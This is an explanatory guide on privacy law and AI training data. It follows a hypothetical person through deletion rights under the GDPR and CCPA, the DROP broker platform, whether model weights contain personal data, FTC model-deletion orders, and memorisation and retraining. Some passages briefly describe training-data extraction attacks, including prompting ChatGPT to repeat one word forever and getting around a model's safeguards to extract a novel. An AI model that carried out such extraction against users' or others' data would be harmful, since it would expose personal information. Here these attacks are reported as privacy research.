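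Some dataset makers use contracts to try to extend removals to copies people have already downloaded. The research project BigCode built The Stack, a large collection of public source code, and lets programmers check whether their code is included and ask for its removal. Anyone who downloads the collection agrees to update to the newest version, so removals should reach users who comply. Katrin could use this process for her twelve lines of Python if they were on a code-hosting site, whether or not they are personal data.

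Common Crawl's response to news publishers' removal requests is a more discouraging example. Common Crawl told a Danish organisation of rights holders that it had removed about half of their material. In November 2025, however, the journalist Alex Reisner reported in The Atlantic that none of the archive's content files appeared to have changed since 2016. Common Crawl's director explained that the file format was meant to be "immutable". The archive's public search tool also showed no captures for sites whose articles were still in the files. Common Crawl denied misleading anyone.

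The publishers were asserting copyright, so a personal request might fare differently, but the storage problem would be the same. If Katrin finds her thread through the index search described earlier, she knows that Common Crawl copied it. After a removal request, however, an empty result may mean only that the index has changed.

Katrin, in Freiburg, also has a weak legal position against Common Crawl. The CCPA does not bind it because it is a non-profit. Because it is American, she would have to show that copying European web pages amounts to monitoring people's behaviour before the GDPR applied. She will often do better with the developers that use the archive, particularly those with an office in the EU.

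### The gap for public information in California

Companies would refuse most of this section's letters if a California resident sent them, because the CCPA's rights do not cover "publicly available" information. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 435* (2026), a staff analysis of a bill, traces this exclusion back to the original Act of 2018, when it covered only government records, and not even those if a company used them for an incompatible purpose. Legislators expanded the exclusion in 2019 by dropping that condition. The 2020 ballot measure, which strengthened the Act in other ways, added the two large categories that matter for scraping. The first is information that a business reasonably believes the person made public or that comes from widely distributed media. The second is information that other people pass on about her.

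Information passed on by others could even include Katrin's migraines, if she told a friend about them without asking the friend to keep quiet and the friend then wrote about them. A companion analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 923* (2026), concludes that this category allows a business to keep any data it scrapes. That goes slightly too far. A photograph that Katrin showed only to named friends does not become public because one of them reposts it, and neither would a leaked medical file like Lapine's. But the company decides, at least at first, whether information counts as public, and it needs only a reasonable belief that it does.

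SB 435 would have removed the wording on reasonable belief and deleted the category of information passed on by others. The state Senate passed an earlier version 39 to 0, before the bill was rewritten to address this question. Consumer groups supported the new text, and the California Chamber of Commerce and technology associations opposed it. According to LegiScan's *CA SB435*, the Assembly's appropriations committee held the bill on 13 August 2026, so the wide exclusion stays.

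### The deletion law that starts in January 2027

A second gap is that, until the end of 2026, a Californian can make a business delete only information that it collected *from* her. An AI developer that bought Katrin's purchase history from a broker can therefore keep it. Governor Newsom signed SB 923 on 27 September to change this, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to CalPrivacy's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026).

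In the text published by CalMatters (2026), the amendment adds two words to the statute, so that the right to delete covers any personal information the business has collected "from or about" the consumer. The legislature states that it intends the right to apply regardless of the data's source. Nothing in the new wording limits the right to data collected after the law takes effect, so a request in 2027 should cover data bought in 2024. A business that got the data elsewhere may keep a record of the request and the minimum it needs to make sure the data stays deleted. Companies that operate only online must offer a web form or portal for requests as well as an email address.

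The same exceptions to deletion apply, but some are a poor fit for bought data. The internal-use exception depends on the person's relationship with the business and the context in which she provided the information. Katrin has no relationship with a developer that bought her data, and she gave it no information herself. The research exception requires her informed consent. A developer might have a stronger argument that it is exercising free speech, but the courts would have to decide whether that holds.

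SB 923 does not change the definition of personal information. CalPrivacy's director, Tom Kemp, described the result as "deletion, no matter how the business got that information", which is true of bought data but not of most scraped data. The table assumes that the company is large enough for the CCPA to apply and that no exception applies.

| What an AI developer holds about Katrin in Fresno | Request in December 2026 | Request from January 2027 |
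|---|---|---|
| Chats she typed into its own chatbot | Must delete | Must delete |
| Purchase or location history bought from a broker | May keep | Must delete |
| A friends-only photograph that a friend passed on | May keep | Must delete |
| Measurements of her face, made from public photographs without her knowledge | Can argue that it did not collect them from her | Must delete |
| Her scraped forum post or open photo page | May keep | May keep |

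For the middle three rows, she should send the request in January. She should address it to the business itself, because a contractor that only handles data for the business may refuse requests sent to it directly.

The staff analysis of SB 923 lists two other gaps, the Act's broad exceptions and its exclusion of small businesses and non-profits. Its example of an excluded non-profit is OpenAI, which is misleading because a for-profit company runs ChatGPT. Business groups had asked for the option of excluding a person's data from further processing instead of deleting it. The committee's staff rejected this because voters had provided for both rights.

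### One request to every data broker

Data brokers already have a stricter duty under the Delete Act of 2023. The Act covers only businesses that sell the data they gather, so a developer that scrapes or buys data for its own model without selling it is not a broker. The Act does cover brokers that supply developers. If one of these brokers deletes Katrin's record, that can keep it out of later sales, but not out of a dataset already delivered.

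The Act created the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform, or DROP, which CalPrivacy opened to the public on 1 January 2026. Only California residents can use it, so Katrin in Freiburg would have to write to each broker separately under Article 17. In Fresno, the process described in CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026) and CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) goes as follows:

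1. Katrin proves that she lives in California through a gateway run by the state's technology department. DROP stores only the fact that she passed.
2. She enters her name, email address, telephone number and other details, some of them for a second time because DROP never received the first set. She can add the advertising identifier of her phone, the identifier of her television and her car's identification number.
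3. DROP turns each entry into a *hash*, a scrambled code that is always the same for the same input and cannot practically be reversed. She gets a DROP ID, which she should keep to herself, because anyone who has it can see and edit her request.
4. Each broker downloads lists of hashes, tidies its own records into the same format, hashes them and compares the codes. Only a match tells it whose record to delete.
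5. The broker must delete everything it holds about a matched person, apart from exempt data, and stop selling it. Since 1 August 2026 it has had to repeat the process at least every 45 days, and it must delete the data again if it reacquires them.

Hashes match only if the identifiers behind them are the same, so if Katrin enters only her current email address and a broker has only the one she gave up in 2019, the broker will find nothing. She should therefore enter old email addresses and phone numbers as well. This won't help with posts she wrote under her pseudonym, nordlicht77. A broker selling a file of forum posts sorted by username has no email address to compare, so DROP will not connect those posts with her.

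The results appear under her DROP ID and can take 90 days. "Deleted" covers only the data the broker was obliged to delete. "Exempt" means the broker found her data but may lawfully keep it, for instance because it comes from public records or she gave it to the broker directly. "Opted out" means her details matched several people, so the broker may keep the data but not sell it. "Record not found" could mean the broker has no data on her or the identifiers did not match. "Pending" means the broker has not yet dealt with her request.

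AB 883, signed in 2026, shortens the cycle from 45 to 30 days, according to the law firm WilmerHale's review of the legislative session, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

### Penalties, and whether brokers comply

Sign-ups passed 325,000 by 10 July and 550,000 by the start of October, out of about 39 million Californians. Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests* reports that the agency had a one-time budget of $7.9 million to publicise the platform.

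*DROP Is Now Live*, a note from the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, explains that a broker that fails to process a deletion request may owe $200 per request for each day the information remains. A broker that ignored a thousand valid requests for 30 days would face $6 million in fines, which should deter any firm that expects to be caught.

The penalties so far are much smaller and mostly concern registration. CalPrivacy's *Board decisions* lists nine companies in Delete Act cases between November 2025 and August 2026, including S&P Global. Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers* reports that SalesIntel Research, a Virginia broker, will pay $36,400 for registering late and has committed to honouring DROP requests. That equals 182 days at $200 a day, which is also the rate for failing to register. The case against LocateSmarter, an Iowa broker, also covered its demands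 for unnecessary information from people who wanted to opt out, according to Law360's *Calif. Agency Reveals 1st Privacy Action Against Data Broker*.

None of these orders punished a broker for ignoring DROP. The latest is dated 27 August, more than two weeks before the end of the first 45-day cycle, so it was too early for such a case.

According to the agency, by October at least one broker had deleted information about 99% of the people who signed up, and at least a hundred brokers had done so for 70% of them. These figures rely on statuses that brokers report themselves, and nobody outside has checked them. The agency described them as results for the first three months, though it published them only two months after processing began. The figures still show that the matching works at scale, since a broken system would have returned "record not found" nearly everywhere.

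Independent tests had worse results, but they all predate the platform. Researchers at the University of California, Irvine, led by Elina van Kempen, sent access requests to all 543 brokers then on the state's register and reported in 2025 that 43% never answered. In 2024 Consumer Reports tested services that promise to remove people from people-search websites, which sell addresses and phone numbers to anyone. The services removed only 35% of the listings within four months, while the testers' own manual requests removed 70%. Much of what those sites sell comes from public records, which DROP does not cover either.

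Outside audits of the brokers become compulsory only on 1 January 2028, and then every three years, according to Manatt's *California’s First-of-Its-Kind Data Deletion Platform Goes Live*. Meanwhile, Katrin can send a request to know what data they hold on her to a few brokers that report "deleted", preferably ones that have told the registry they sell to AI developers. If one of them sends back her old address, she has evidence for a complaint.

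## Whether the law requires erasing data from a trained model

Suppose a developer accepts Katrin's objection and deletes her 2021 forum post from its dataset after training a model on that dataset. She can demand a change to the model only if it contains personal data about her, because Article 17 covers nothing else. If it does, there are also the legal questions of what counts as erasing the data and how much the developer has to spend on doing so.

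There is little dispute that a chatbot's answers can be personal data. If one tells a stranger that nordlicht77 works in a hospital laboratory in Freiburg, the company running the chatbot has to deal with that answer as personal data. Whether the model weights are also personal data is disputed, and this affects more than erasure requests. If they are, merely storing them is processing, and a firm that downloads an open model becomes responsible for the data of everyone in it. *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models* (2025), from Germany's federal data protection commissioner (BfDI), asks whether every prompt processes the personal data represented in a model, even if the prompt is for something unrelated, such as a cake recipe.

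### The argument that a model stores nobody's data

The fullest official argument that the law doesn't cover a model's weights is in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper from Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI). The paper starts by explaining that software cuts text into *tokens*, which are mostly fragments of words, so "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Training then adjusts the weights, billions of numbers that capture which tokens tend to follow which others in a given context. The model learns that "ller" often comes after "Mü", but it has no entry for Mia Müller.

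The EU's Court of Justice has treated IP addresses, vehicle identification numbers and exam answers as personal data. HmbBfDI argues that these all point to or describe a particular person, while tokens and the relations between them do neither. It also rejects a comparison with encrypted files, because a key restores an encrypted file exactly but no key can restore the training data from a model.

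Researchers have nevertheless made models reproduce training data. HmbBfDI answers that a model can produce a true statement by chance, and that an attacker needs the original dataset to prove otherwise. The Court also considers only means of identification that are lawful and take reasonable effort. HmbBfDI thinks elaborate attacks may meet neither condition, and that getting around a developer's protections might break German criminal law.

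On this view, Katrin can use her rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not over the model itself, and a company can lawfully use a model that somebody else trained unlawfully. According to Francis, Do and Gray in *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?*, Denmark's regulator took a similar position in 2023, treating a model as the result of processing personal data and a successful attack on a model as a data breach.

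The argument from fragments would also imply that a newspaper sentence can't describe Mia Müller, because the letters in it don't. A model's information lies in the relations between its tokens. If those relations make it complete "Mia Müller was born on" with the right date, it matters little that no single number holds the date. HmbBfDI also stresses that nobody can fully reconstruct a training dataset from a model, but Mia Müller would only be asking about her own data. The Future of Privacy Forum (2024), an American non-profit, points out that a model can reproduce some personal information even if the full dataset can't be reconstructed.

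The evidence on extraction is also less favourable to HmbBfDI than its paper suggests. The paper mainly discusses fine-tuned models, which have been trained further for a particular task, but in 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered about 600 memorised passages from GPT-2, an ordinary pre-trained model. Some contained names, phone numbers and email addresses, and some appeared in only one training document. In 2023 another team spent about $200 in fees getting ChatGPT to output training text by asking it to repeat one word forever. HmbBfDI objects that the $200 leaves out the team's expertise and the nine terabytes of text it used for checking. But someone looking for Katrin's phone number can check it by ringing, and does not need to prove where the chatbot got it.

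HmbBfDI's argument is stronger for most individuals. The GPT-2 passages were a tiny share of the training data, and a model is much more likely to keep text that was repeated many times in training. Katrin's remark about her night shift appeared on one page of one forum. A model trained on it only once probably can't reproduce it, so HmbBfDI's conclusion may be right for her even though it fails as a general rule.

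The authority may have changed its mind. The law professor Pesch (2025) reports in *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten* that it explicitly gave up its view at the Cologne hearing on Meta's AI training. Her account is second-hand, based on two independent sources.

### The EDPB's test

The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which accepted legitimate interest as a possible basis for AI training, also addresses this question. The board declined to treat every model trained on personal data as anonymous and told regulators to decide case by case. A model is anonymous only if both of these likelihoods are "insignificant" for every person whose data went into it:

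- that someone extracts personal data about them directly from the model, including by statistical inference;
- that someone obtains such data by querying the model, whether or not they meant to.

To decide whether a model is anonymous, regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify people from it. Relevant factors include cost, time, available technology and any extra information an attacker might have. The same model might therefore count as anonymous while only a company's staff can reach it, but not once it is public. Some models never count as anonymous, such as one tuned on recordings of a person to imitate their voice.

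The developer must supply the evidence, which can cover how it chose its sources, what it filtered out, which privacy techniques it used in training and how well the model resisted attacks. The EDPB warns that passing a test shows resistance only to the attacks tried. Output filters make it harder to extract data by querying the model, but they may not hinder someone who has the weights.

The words "for every person" make this test hard to pass, since one retrievable phone number can be enough to fail it. Pesch thinks that public general-purpose language models fail, because privacy researchers keep extracting personal data from them and users can get some with a prompt as simple as "Who is…". France's regulator, CNIL, broadly agrees. Its *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) says that large language models trained on data from public sources generally contain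 extractable personal data, and mentions public figures in particular. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* goes further and treats language models as personal data throughout their development, including when researchers publish them.

A model that fails the test falls under the GDPR, but that does not show it holds anything about Katrin. A chatbot that can give an actor's birthday may have kept nothing from Katrin's post, so she still needs some evidence that it holds data about her.

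*Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen* (Bortnikov and Gosten, 2026), written by two officials on the German commissioner's staff, summarises 30 responses to the commissioner's consultation. One sixth of the responses said a language model is always anonymous, one sixth said it never is, and the rest wanted a risk-based assessment. 37% called the risk of extraction real or high, and 27% called it low. More than half of the responses came from business, and they were not a random sample, so the percentages don't measure expert opinion.

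### Whether the answer depends on who is asking

In *Language models with and without personal data*, David Rosenthal, a lawyer at the Swiss firm VISCHER, argues that a model contains personal data only from the perspective of those who write its prompts or see its answers. They must be reasonably likely to enter a prompt that brings out the data, which depends partly on whether they have any interest in doing so, and they must be able to identify the person concerned.

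A logistics firm that uses a model to summarise delivery notes would then hold no personal data about Katrin, even if the weights could produce her post. But her colleagues at the laboratory might well ask about nordlicht77 and recognise her from the answer. A public chatbot with hundreds of millions of users is likely to have someone among them who could do the same, so the approach helps its operator much less than it helps the logistics firm.

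The Court of Justice moved in a similar direction in *EDPS v SRB*, a 2025 judgment about pseudonymised data. *It's nothing personal* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, explains that the same data may be personal for an organisation that can link them to someone but not for a recipient that can't. The firm expects this to help developers who receive large datasets from third parties. A developer with Katrin's post but not her username could use the ruling, though the remark about the laboratory would weaken the developer's case.

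The Commission's Digital Omnibus originally proposed adding a similar idea to the GDPR's definition of personal data. Lawgent's *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026) discusses an October 2026 paper by the law professor Douwe Korff, who welcomes the withdrawal of that proposal but says attempts to revive it continue. If one succeeded, more developers could argue that their models contain no personal data.

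### Models trained unlawfully

The dispute over weights also affects what happens when a developer had no right to use the data. The EDPB's opinion covers three scenarios.

| What happened | The EDPB's view |
|---|---|
| The developer trained unlawfully, the model still contains personal data, and the same company now uses it | Regulators decide case by case whether the later use is unlawful too. If the company relies on legitimate interest, the unlawful training counts against it. |
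| The same, but a different company now uses the model | That company should have checked where the data came from, and whether a regulator or court had found a breach. The riskier its use, the more closely it should have checked. |
| The developer trained unlawfully, but made the model anonymous before anyone used it | The GDPR does not apply to running the model, so the earlier breach does not carry over. It still applies to any new personal data that users enter. |

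In the third row, regulators keep their powers over the original training, even though the row appears to reward a developer that trains a model unlawfully and then anonymizes it. A company's unsupported claim that its model is anonymous also isn't enough. HmbBfDI would put nearly every language model in that row, so its view of the weights matters a great deal to companies that use other people's models.

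When regulators find a breach, they can fine the developer, temporarily restrict its processing or order it to erase part of the dataset. If erasing part is not possible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset, the model or both. The order has to be proportionate, and a regulator may consider whether retraining would solve the problem instead. Regulators may also order the erasure of unlawfully processed data even if nobody has requested it. National law can go further. Italy's data protection code, for example, bars anyone from using data processed in breach of the rules.

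### Song lyrics in the weights

A regional court in Munich has examined whether a language model stores what it can reproduce, but under copyright law. GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. In November 2025 the court ruled mostly in GEMA's favour.

ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models store no particular training text and only reflect what they have learned from the whole dataset, and that the user who prompts an answer is responsible for it. The court compared the lyrics with the answers and found that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. It concluded that the models had memorised the lyrics and that this was itself a reproduction, because copyright covers copying in any form. The copy counted even though it consisted of probability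 values spread over the parameters, since a person could perceive the lyrics with technical help.

The court also refused to apply the copyright exception for text and data mining. In its view, the exception covers copies a developer makes to analyse works, but not works that remain in the finished model. It held OpenAI responsible for the answers. The ruling was not final when the court issued it.

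If the same reasoning applied to personal data, it would defeat HmbBfDI's argument that a model made of token relations stores nothing. But copyright infringement depends on whether someone has copied a work, while the GDPR test depends on whether information relates to an identifiable person and who can reasonably access it. The court also had answers from the model that matched the lyrics. Popular lyrics appear on many websites, so a model is much more likely to memorise them than Katrin's remark.

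A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached a different result in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. It held that the weights of an image generator were not an "infringing copy" of the photographs used in training, because the model did not store them. The two cases differed in law, kind of model and evidence, but together they suggest that judges will look at what a particular model can be shown to reproduce. The EDPB takes a similar approach to personal data.

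### California's "capable of outputting"

California's AB 1008, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2024, amended the CCPA to say that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats". Its examples are compressed or encrypted files, metadata, and "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information".

An earlier version of AB 1008 named "the model weights of artificial neural networks" in place of the present wording. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1008 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024), Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill, argued for covering weights on the grounds that generative models can recite long passages of their training data. She also compared a language model to a .zip file, citing research by Google DeepMind and Meta, and said that a business could use a model to compress people's records and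 pass them to a buyer. Industry groups replied that developers could not carry out deletion requests on weights. She then agreed to the present wording to make the provision clearer.

Business groups still objected after the change. In the California Chamber of Commerce's *AB 1008 (Bauer-Kahan) California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018* (2024), a letter asking the governor for a veto, they wrote that "Model weights are just numbers" and quoted HmbBfDI's paper in support. They also argued that Bauer-Kahan had misread the research, which showed that a trained model can compress other files, not that the model is a compressed copy of its training data. They were right about the research, but their argument about numbers is weak. Every digital photograph is also just numbers, and what matters is what someone can recover from them.

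Their complaint about vagueness is harder to answer, since neither the bill nor the CCPA defines an "AI system". If the term means the whole product, including its filters, a company that blocks every answer about Katrin may no longer have a system capable of outputting her information. If the term also covers the underlying model, the information is still there. Francis and colleagues note that the legislature's final floor analysis lists four ways to comply with a deletion request: filtering inputs and outputs, leaving the person's information out of the training data, fine-tuning the model, or changing its parameters directly. This list supports the first reading, because a company could apparently comply by filtering without changing the model's weights. Francis and colleagues expect the state's attorney general or its privacy agency to settle the point.

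The agency's staff supported the bill as a restatement of existing law. Mahoney wrote that businesses already had to answer requests to access, correct and delete personal information in AI systems. Her memo cites researchers at Indiana University who entered names and email addresses of New York Times reporters through ChatGPT's programming interface, after which queries could return such details.

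AB 1008 helps Katrin, in Fresno, mostly with her chats. The CCPA probably still doesn't cover her forum post in any form, because the post is publicly available information. If the chatbot company trained a model on her messages about migraines, and the system can output them, her right to delete should apply to the system as well as to the stored chats. Francis and colleagues observe that, under the broad reading, licensing a model would carry the same duties as licensing a large database of personal information. Californians might be able to use their right to opt out of sales against a company that licenses such a model.

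### Retrain, unlearn, filter or wait

If a model does contain Katrin's data and she has a valid ground for erasure, one remedy is to retrain it from scratch without her post, which would certainly remove the post's influence. Grasshoff and colleagues cite legal scholars who conclude that Article 17 entitles people to ask for this, since no other known method comes with a proof that it works. A large model can cost many millions to train, so few regulators are likely to order retraining for one forum post.

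CNIL has the most detailed official answer. It weighs how sensitive the data are, and the harm if the model disclosed them, against how difficult and expensive the remedy would be. A person has a strong claim if a chatbot falsely describes them as a criminal or as dead. CNIL contrasts this with a public figure who asks to be removed from a model that properly informs users about public figures. According to the guidance as quoted by Grasshoff and colleagues, the developer may in principle reject that request because retraining costs so much.

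CNIL's reasoning fits erasure requests based on an objection better than those based on unlawful processing. It derives the balancing mainly from the right to object, under which a company may continue if it has compelling grounds. Article 17 has no general exception for expense, and a developer that processed data unlawfully has no compelling grounds to weigh against erasure. It would have to rely on broader principles, such as its freedom to conduct a business. An EDPB task force on ChatGPT also wrote that "technical impossibility cannot be invoked to justify non-compliance" with the GDPR. If a company trained on Katrin's migraine chats without a valid exception for health data, she should therefore argue that the training was unlawful as well as object to it.

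The table lists the main options. The last column is an inference from the criteria of CNIL and the EDPB, since neither body has ranked the options this way.

| Response | Effect on the existing model | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain without the data | A new model replaces it | Serious harm, or unlawful training on many people's data |
| Unlearning | Its weights change to reduce the data's influence | The developer can show that the model no longer gives up the data |
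| Output filter | None, but the surrounding system blocks certain answers | Retraining would be disproportionate |
| Leave the data out of the next model | None | The data are harmless, the next model is due soon and a filter covers the gap |

The usual outcome will probably be a combination of the last two. PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR* reports that developers may retrain periodically, and so handle many requests at once. If retraining is disproportionate, CNIL expects robust filters, and prefers general rules against producing personal data over a blacklist of names. A blacklist, like an opt-out list for scrapers, would have to store Katrin's name. In the German consultation, three quarters of the responses on this point also favoured system-level measures, and only 4% considered unlearning applicable.

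Pesch accepts that a filter can be adequate in an individual case, but disputes developers' claims that unlearning is impossible. She calls it laborious and notes that removing one person's data can make other people's easier to extract. In the joint resolution *DSGVO-Reform* (DSK, 2025), Germany's data protection authorities said that the development, training and operation of AI models needed their own rules.

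A developer can also avoid the question by saying that it cannot find Katrin in the model. CNIL accepts that this will often be true, and that Article 11 then applies. It recommends that developers of generative models keep a procedure for querying the model about a person, and search the training data first if they still have it. If they find her there but can't test the model conclusively, they should confirm that they used her data and that the model may have retained it. Grasshoff and colleagues warn that a broad reading of Article 11 would become a "dangerous loophole".

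Katrin's best evidence is therefore an answer that the developer can reproduce. The EDPB's opinion suggests that developers accept such reports as a voluntary safeguard. Her letter might read:

> I request under Article 17 of the GDPR that you erase my personal data from the model named below. With web search switched off, I entered the attached prompts on the dates shown, and the model disclosed my workplace. Please immediately stop your service from disclosing this information, remove it from your training data, and tell me when you will replace the model. If you consider the model anonymous, please tell me which tests support that. If you refuse because of cost, please explain how you weighed the cost against the harm to me.

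How much a successful request achieves also depends on how the developer distributes its model. Grasshoff and colleagues distinguish developers that keep the weights and sell access, and so can fix everything in one place, from those that supply the weights to business customers. A developer that supplies weights has the same duty to notify recipients as a forum that licenses its archive, and CNIL's view is that it should also send them the updated model. A developer that has published its weights can hardly reach everyone who has them, and nobody can recall the copies. Users have downloaded Meta's Llama models more than a billion times.

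### Orders to delete whole models

The best-known orders to destroy models come from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices and a law on children's online privacy. Most are settlements. Lawyers call the remedy *algorithmic disgorgement* because the company must give up what it built from data it should not have had.

| Year | Company | What triggered the order | What the company had to delete |
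|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy | It collected Facebook data through a personality quiz that falsely promised not to take names or other identifying details | The data, and any algorithms or equations that came from them |
| 2021 | Everalbum, a photo storage app | It misled users about face recognition, and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts after promising to delete them | Those photos, face data taken without consent, and the face recognition models built with users' pictures |
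| 2022 | WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its app Kurbo | It collected data from children under 13 without proper parental consent | The data, and the algorithms derived from them |
| 2023 | Ring, a maker of home cameras | It let staff and contractors view customers' private videos, and used videos to train algorithms without consent | Models and algorithms derived from videos it had reviewed unlawfully |
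| 2023 | Edmodo, an education platform | It collected children's data without valid consent from parents or schools | Models and algorithms developed with those data |
| 2023 | Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain | Its face recognition system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters | The images, and the algorithms developed from them |
| 2024 | Avast, a security software company | It sold browsing data after promising to protect users from tracking | The data it had transferred to its subsidiary Jumpshot, and the products and algorithms derived from them |

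Cambridge Analytica was bankrupt and did not contest its case, so the FTC issued that order as a decision. Its former chief executive and the developer of the quiz app settled. Everalbum was still in business when the FTC imposed the remedy on it. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, said at the time that the agency had previously let offenders keep the algorithms and technology they had built from ill-gotten data.

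These orders show that a regulator can require a company to delete a model without first deciding whether the weights contain anyone's personal data, the question that troubles HmbBfDI and the EDPB. In Everalbum's case, the FTC looked at how the company had obtained users' pictures and treated the models as products of that conduct, so users didn't have to extract their faces from the software. Katrin in Fresno can report a company to the FTC, but only the agency can seek such an order.

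The cases are also a weak guide to what would happen to a large language model. The companies had trained fairly specialised models on their own customers' data. Most agreed to the terms, so courts have hardly tested the remedy. A developer whose general-purpose model draws on billions of web pages would have far more to lose and would probably contest the remedy.

Amazon's 2023 settlement over its voice assistant Alexa is the case closest to an ordinary deletion request. The FTC alleged that Amazon had kept children's voice recordings indefinitely by default and had not fully honoured parents' requests to delete them. Amazon paid $25 million. The order barred it from creating or improving any data product, including a model, with voice recordings that customers had asked it to delete, but did not require it to destroy its existing models.

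## What can technically be removed from a trained model

Amazon could comply with its settlement by keeping the deleted recordings out of future models, which requires little more than checking the training data. Removing one person's record from an existing model is much harder. A developer can retrain the whole model without the record, retrain only the part trained on it, adjust the weights to weaken its influence, or leave the model unchanged and block certain answers. The methods that need less computation generally remove less, and their effects are harder to verify.

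### How one post spreads through the weights

A language model starts as random numbers called weights. The training program picks a small batch of texts, perhaps 32, and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. It then calculates the *loss*, a number that is high when the model gave the real next token a low probability. For every weight, the program works out whether a slightly higher or lower value would reduce the loss, and moves the weight a tiny step in that direction. The program repeats this with the next batch.

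When training reaches Katrin's answer about dates, the answer and the 31 other texts in its batch together produce a single update that changes nearly all the model's weights. An engineer can't simply subtract that update a year later, because every later update started from the weights it produced.

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) add in *Machine Unlearning* that training involves a lot of randomness. The program picks batches at random, and the machines sharing the work aren't exactly synchronized. Two training runs on identical data can therefore end with different weights. If one model was trained on Katrin's post and another wasn't, comparing their weights would not reveal which was which.

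### When a model keeps a record

Most posts leave only a faint influence of this kind, but a model can keep some texts almost word for word. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation from extraction, which people often confuse. Memorisation means that the model's weights hold a piece of training text in some form, while extraction means that the model reproduces the text in its output. Researchers usually measure memorisation by trying to extract text, so they find only the memorised text that their prompts bring out.

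The standard test gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from a training document and checks whether it continues with the other 50 (about 37 words) exactly. A shorter match may be a coincidence, or the prompt may have given the answer away. Cooper applies this standard to a paper reporting that models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a copyrighted book. The paper counted matches of only five words, and for a typical book it searched about a hundred times as much generated text as the book contains. Its prompts also included detailed summaries of the passages. Cooper accepts that the paper's longest matches, some of them hundreds of words, are genuine, but thinks the 85–90% figure is not valid evidence.

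Katrin can make the same mistake when she tests a chatbot. If she asks whether nordlicht77 works in a hospital laboratory, a "yes" proves very little, because she supplied the fact herself. A better test is to ask what the model knows about nordlicht77. The standard test would also miss her remark about the night shift, even if the model recited it perfectly, because the remark is shorter than 37 words.

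*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that commercial models can memorize very long texts. The researchers tested four models in August and September 2025. When simply asked to continue the text, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced 77% and 70% of the first Harry Potter novel nearly word for word. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced almost all of it, but only after the researchers got around its safeguards, and GPT-4.1 stopped after about 4%. Across eleven books still in copyright, most attempts recovered 10% or less. Famous novels exist in many copies online, so these figures show what a model can memorize but are weak evidence of whether it has memorized a particular forum post.

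A better guide to ordinary personal data is an experiment by Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*. They trained pairs of models that differed only in some planted texts, including short biographies and chats. They chose at random how often each text appeared, from never to 256 times, which let them separate the effect of repetition from that of content. Four things made a difference:

- Repetition strengthened memorisation. When a biography had appeared 16 times, someone who already knew the person's other details could recover a missing one almost every time. Someone who knew only the name did much worse.
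- Larger models needed fewer repetitions.
- A larger dataset diluted the planted texts, so the same number of copies left a weaker trace.
- Late exposure mattered more than early exposure. The final model did not memorise texts it had seen only in the first quarter of training, while texts confined to the last quarter were the easiest to extract.

Models trained on paraphrased biographies still memorised the facts in them. At high repetition, the larger of these models recalled the facts from a name alone better than a model trained on exact copies. A developer that removes duplicate pages may miss rewritten versions of Katrin's answer on other sites, and a model could still memorise its contents from those.

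Text that appears only once in the training data is usually hard to extract. But a model can't predict a phone number from general patterns in language, so it can reliably produce the right one only if it has stored it. That may be why some of the passages that Carlini's team extracted from GPT-2 came from a single document. Wei and colleagues also found that models memorise occupations, email addresses and identification codes to different degrees, so a model may retain one fact from a page but not another.

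Their chat experiment comes closest to Katrin's situation, because it linked usernames to personal traits. Given a username, the model picked the right description out of ten hardly more often than chance. Given the description, it picked the right username up to 34% of the time, against 10% by chance, but that took 64 copies of the chat. A colleague who described Katrin to a model would be very unlikely to get nordlicht77 back if her post appeared once in the training data.

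The largest of these models had 8 billion weights and trained on 500 billion tokens, while Meta's Llama 3 models trained on 15 trillion. In a commercial model, each post is a smaller share of the training data, but the model is also larger. The experiment doesn't show how these two differences combine at that scale.

### Retraining without the record

Retraining from scratch is the surest remedy, because the new model is not trained on the record, but the cost depends on the model's size. Wei and colleagues used about 200,000 hours on one type of graphics chip to train and test some twenty small models. At an assumed $2 an hour, that is $400,000. The computing needed for training grows roughly with the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens. By that rule, the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion weights, needed about 1,500 times as much computing as the largest model in the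 experiment. Retraining on that scale takes months, and more requests would arrive before it finished.

Retraining takes much less computing if the data was added late in training. Developers usually train a general model first and then adapt it in shorter stages, which may use customers' conversations. If Katrin's chatbot company used her messages about migraines only in a late stage, it could return to the version saved before that stage and repeat the stage without them. She should ask whether the company used her messages and, if so, at what stage.

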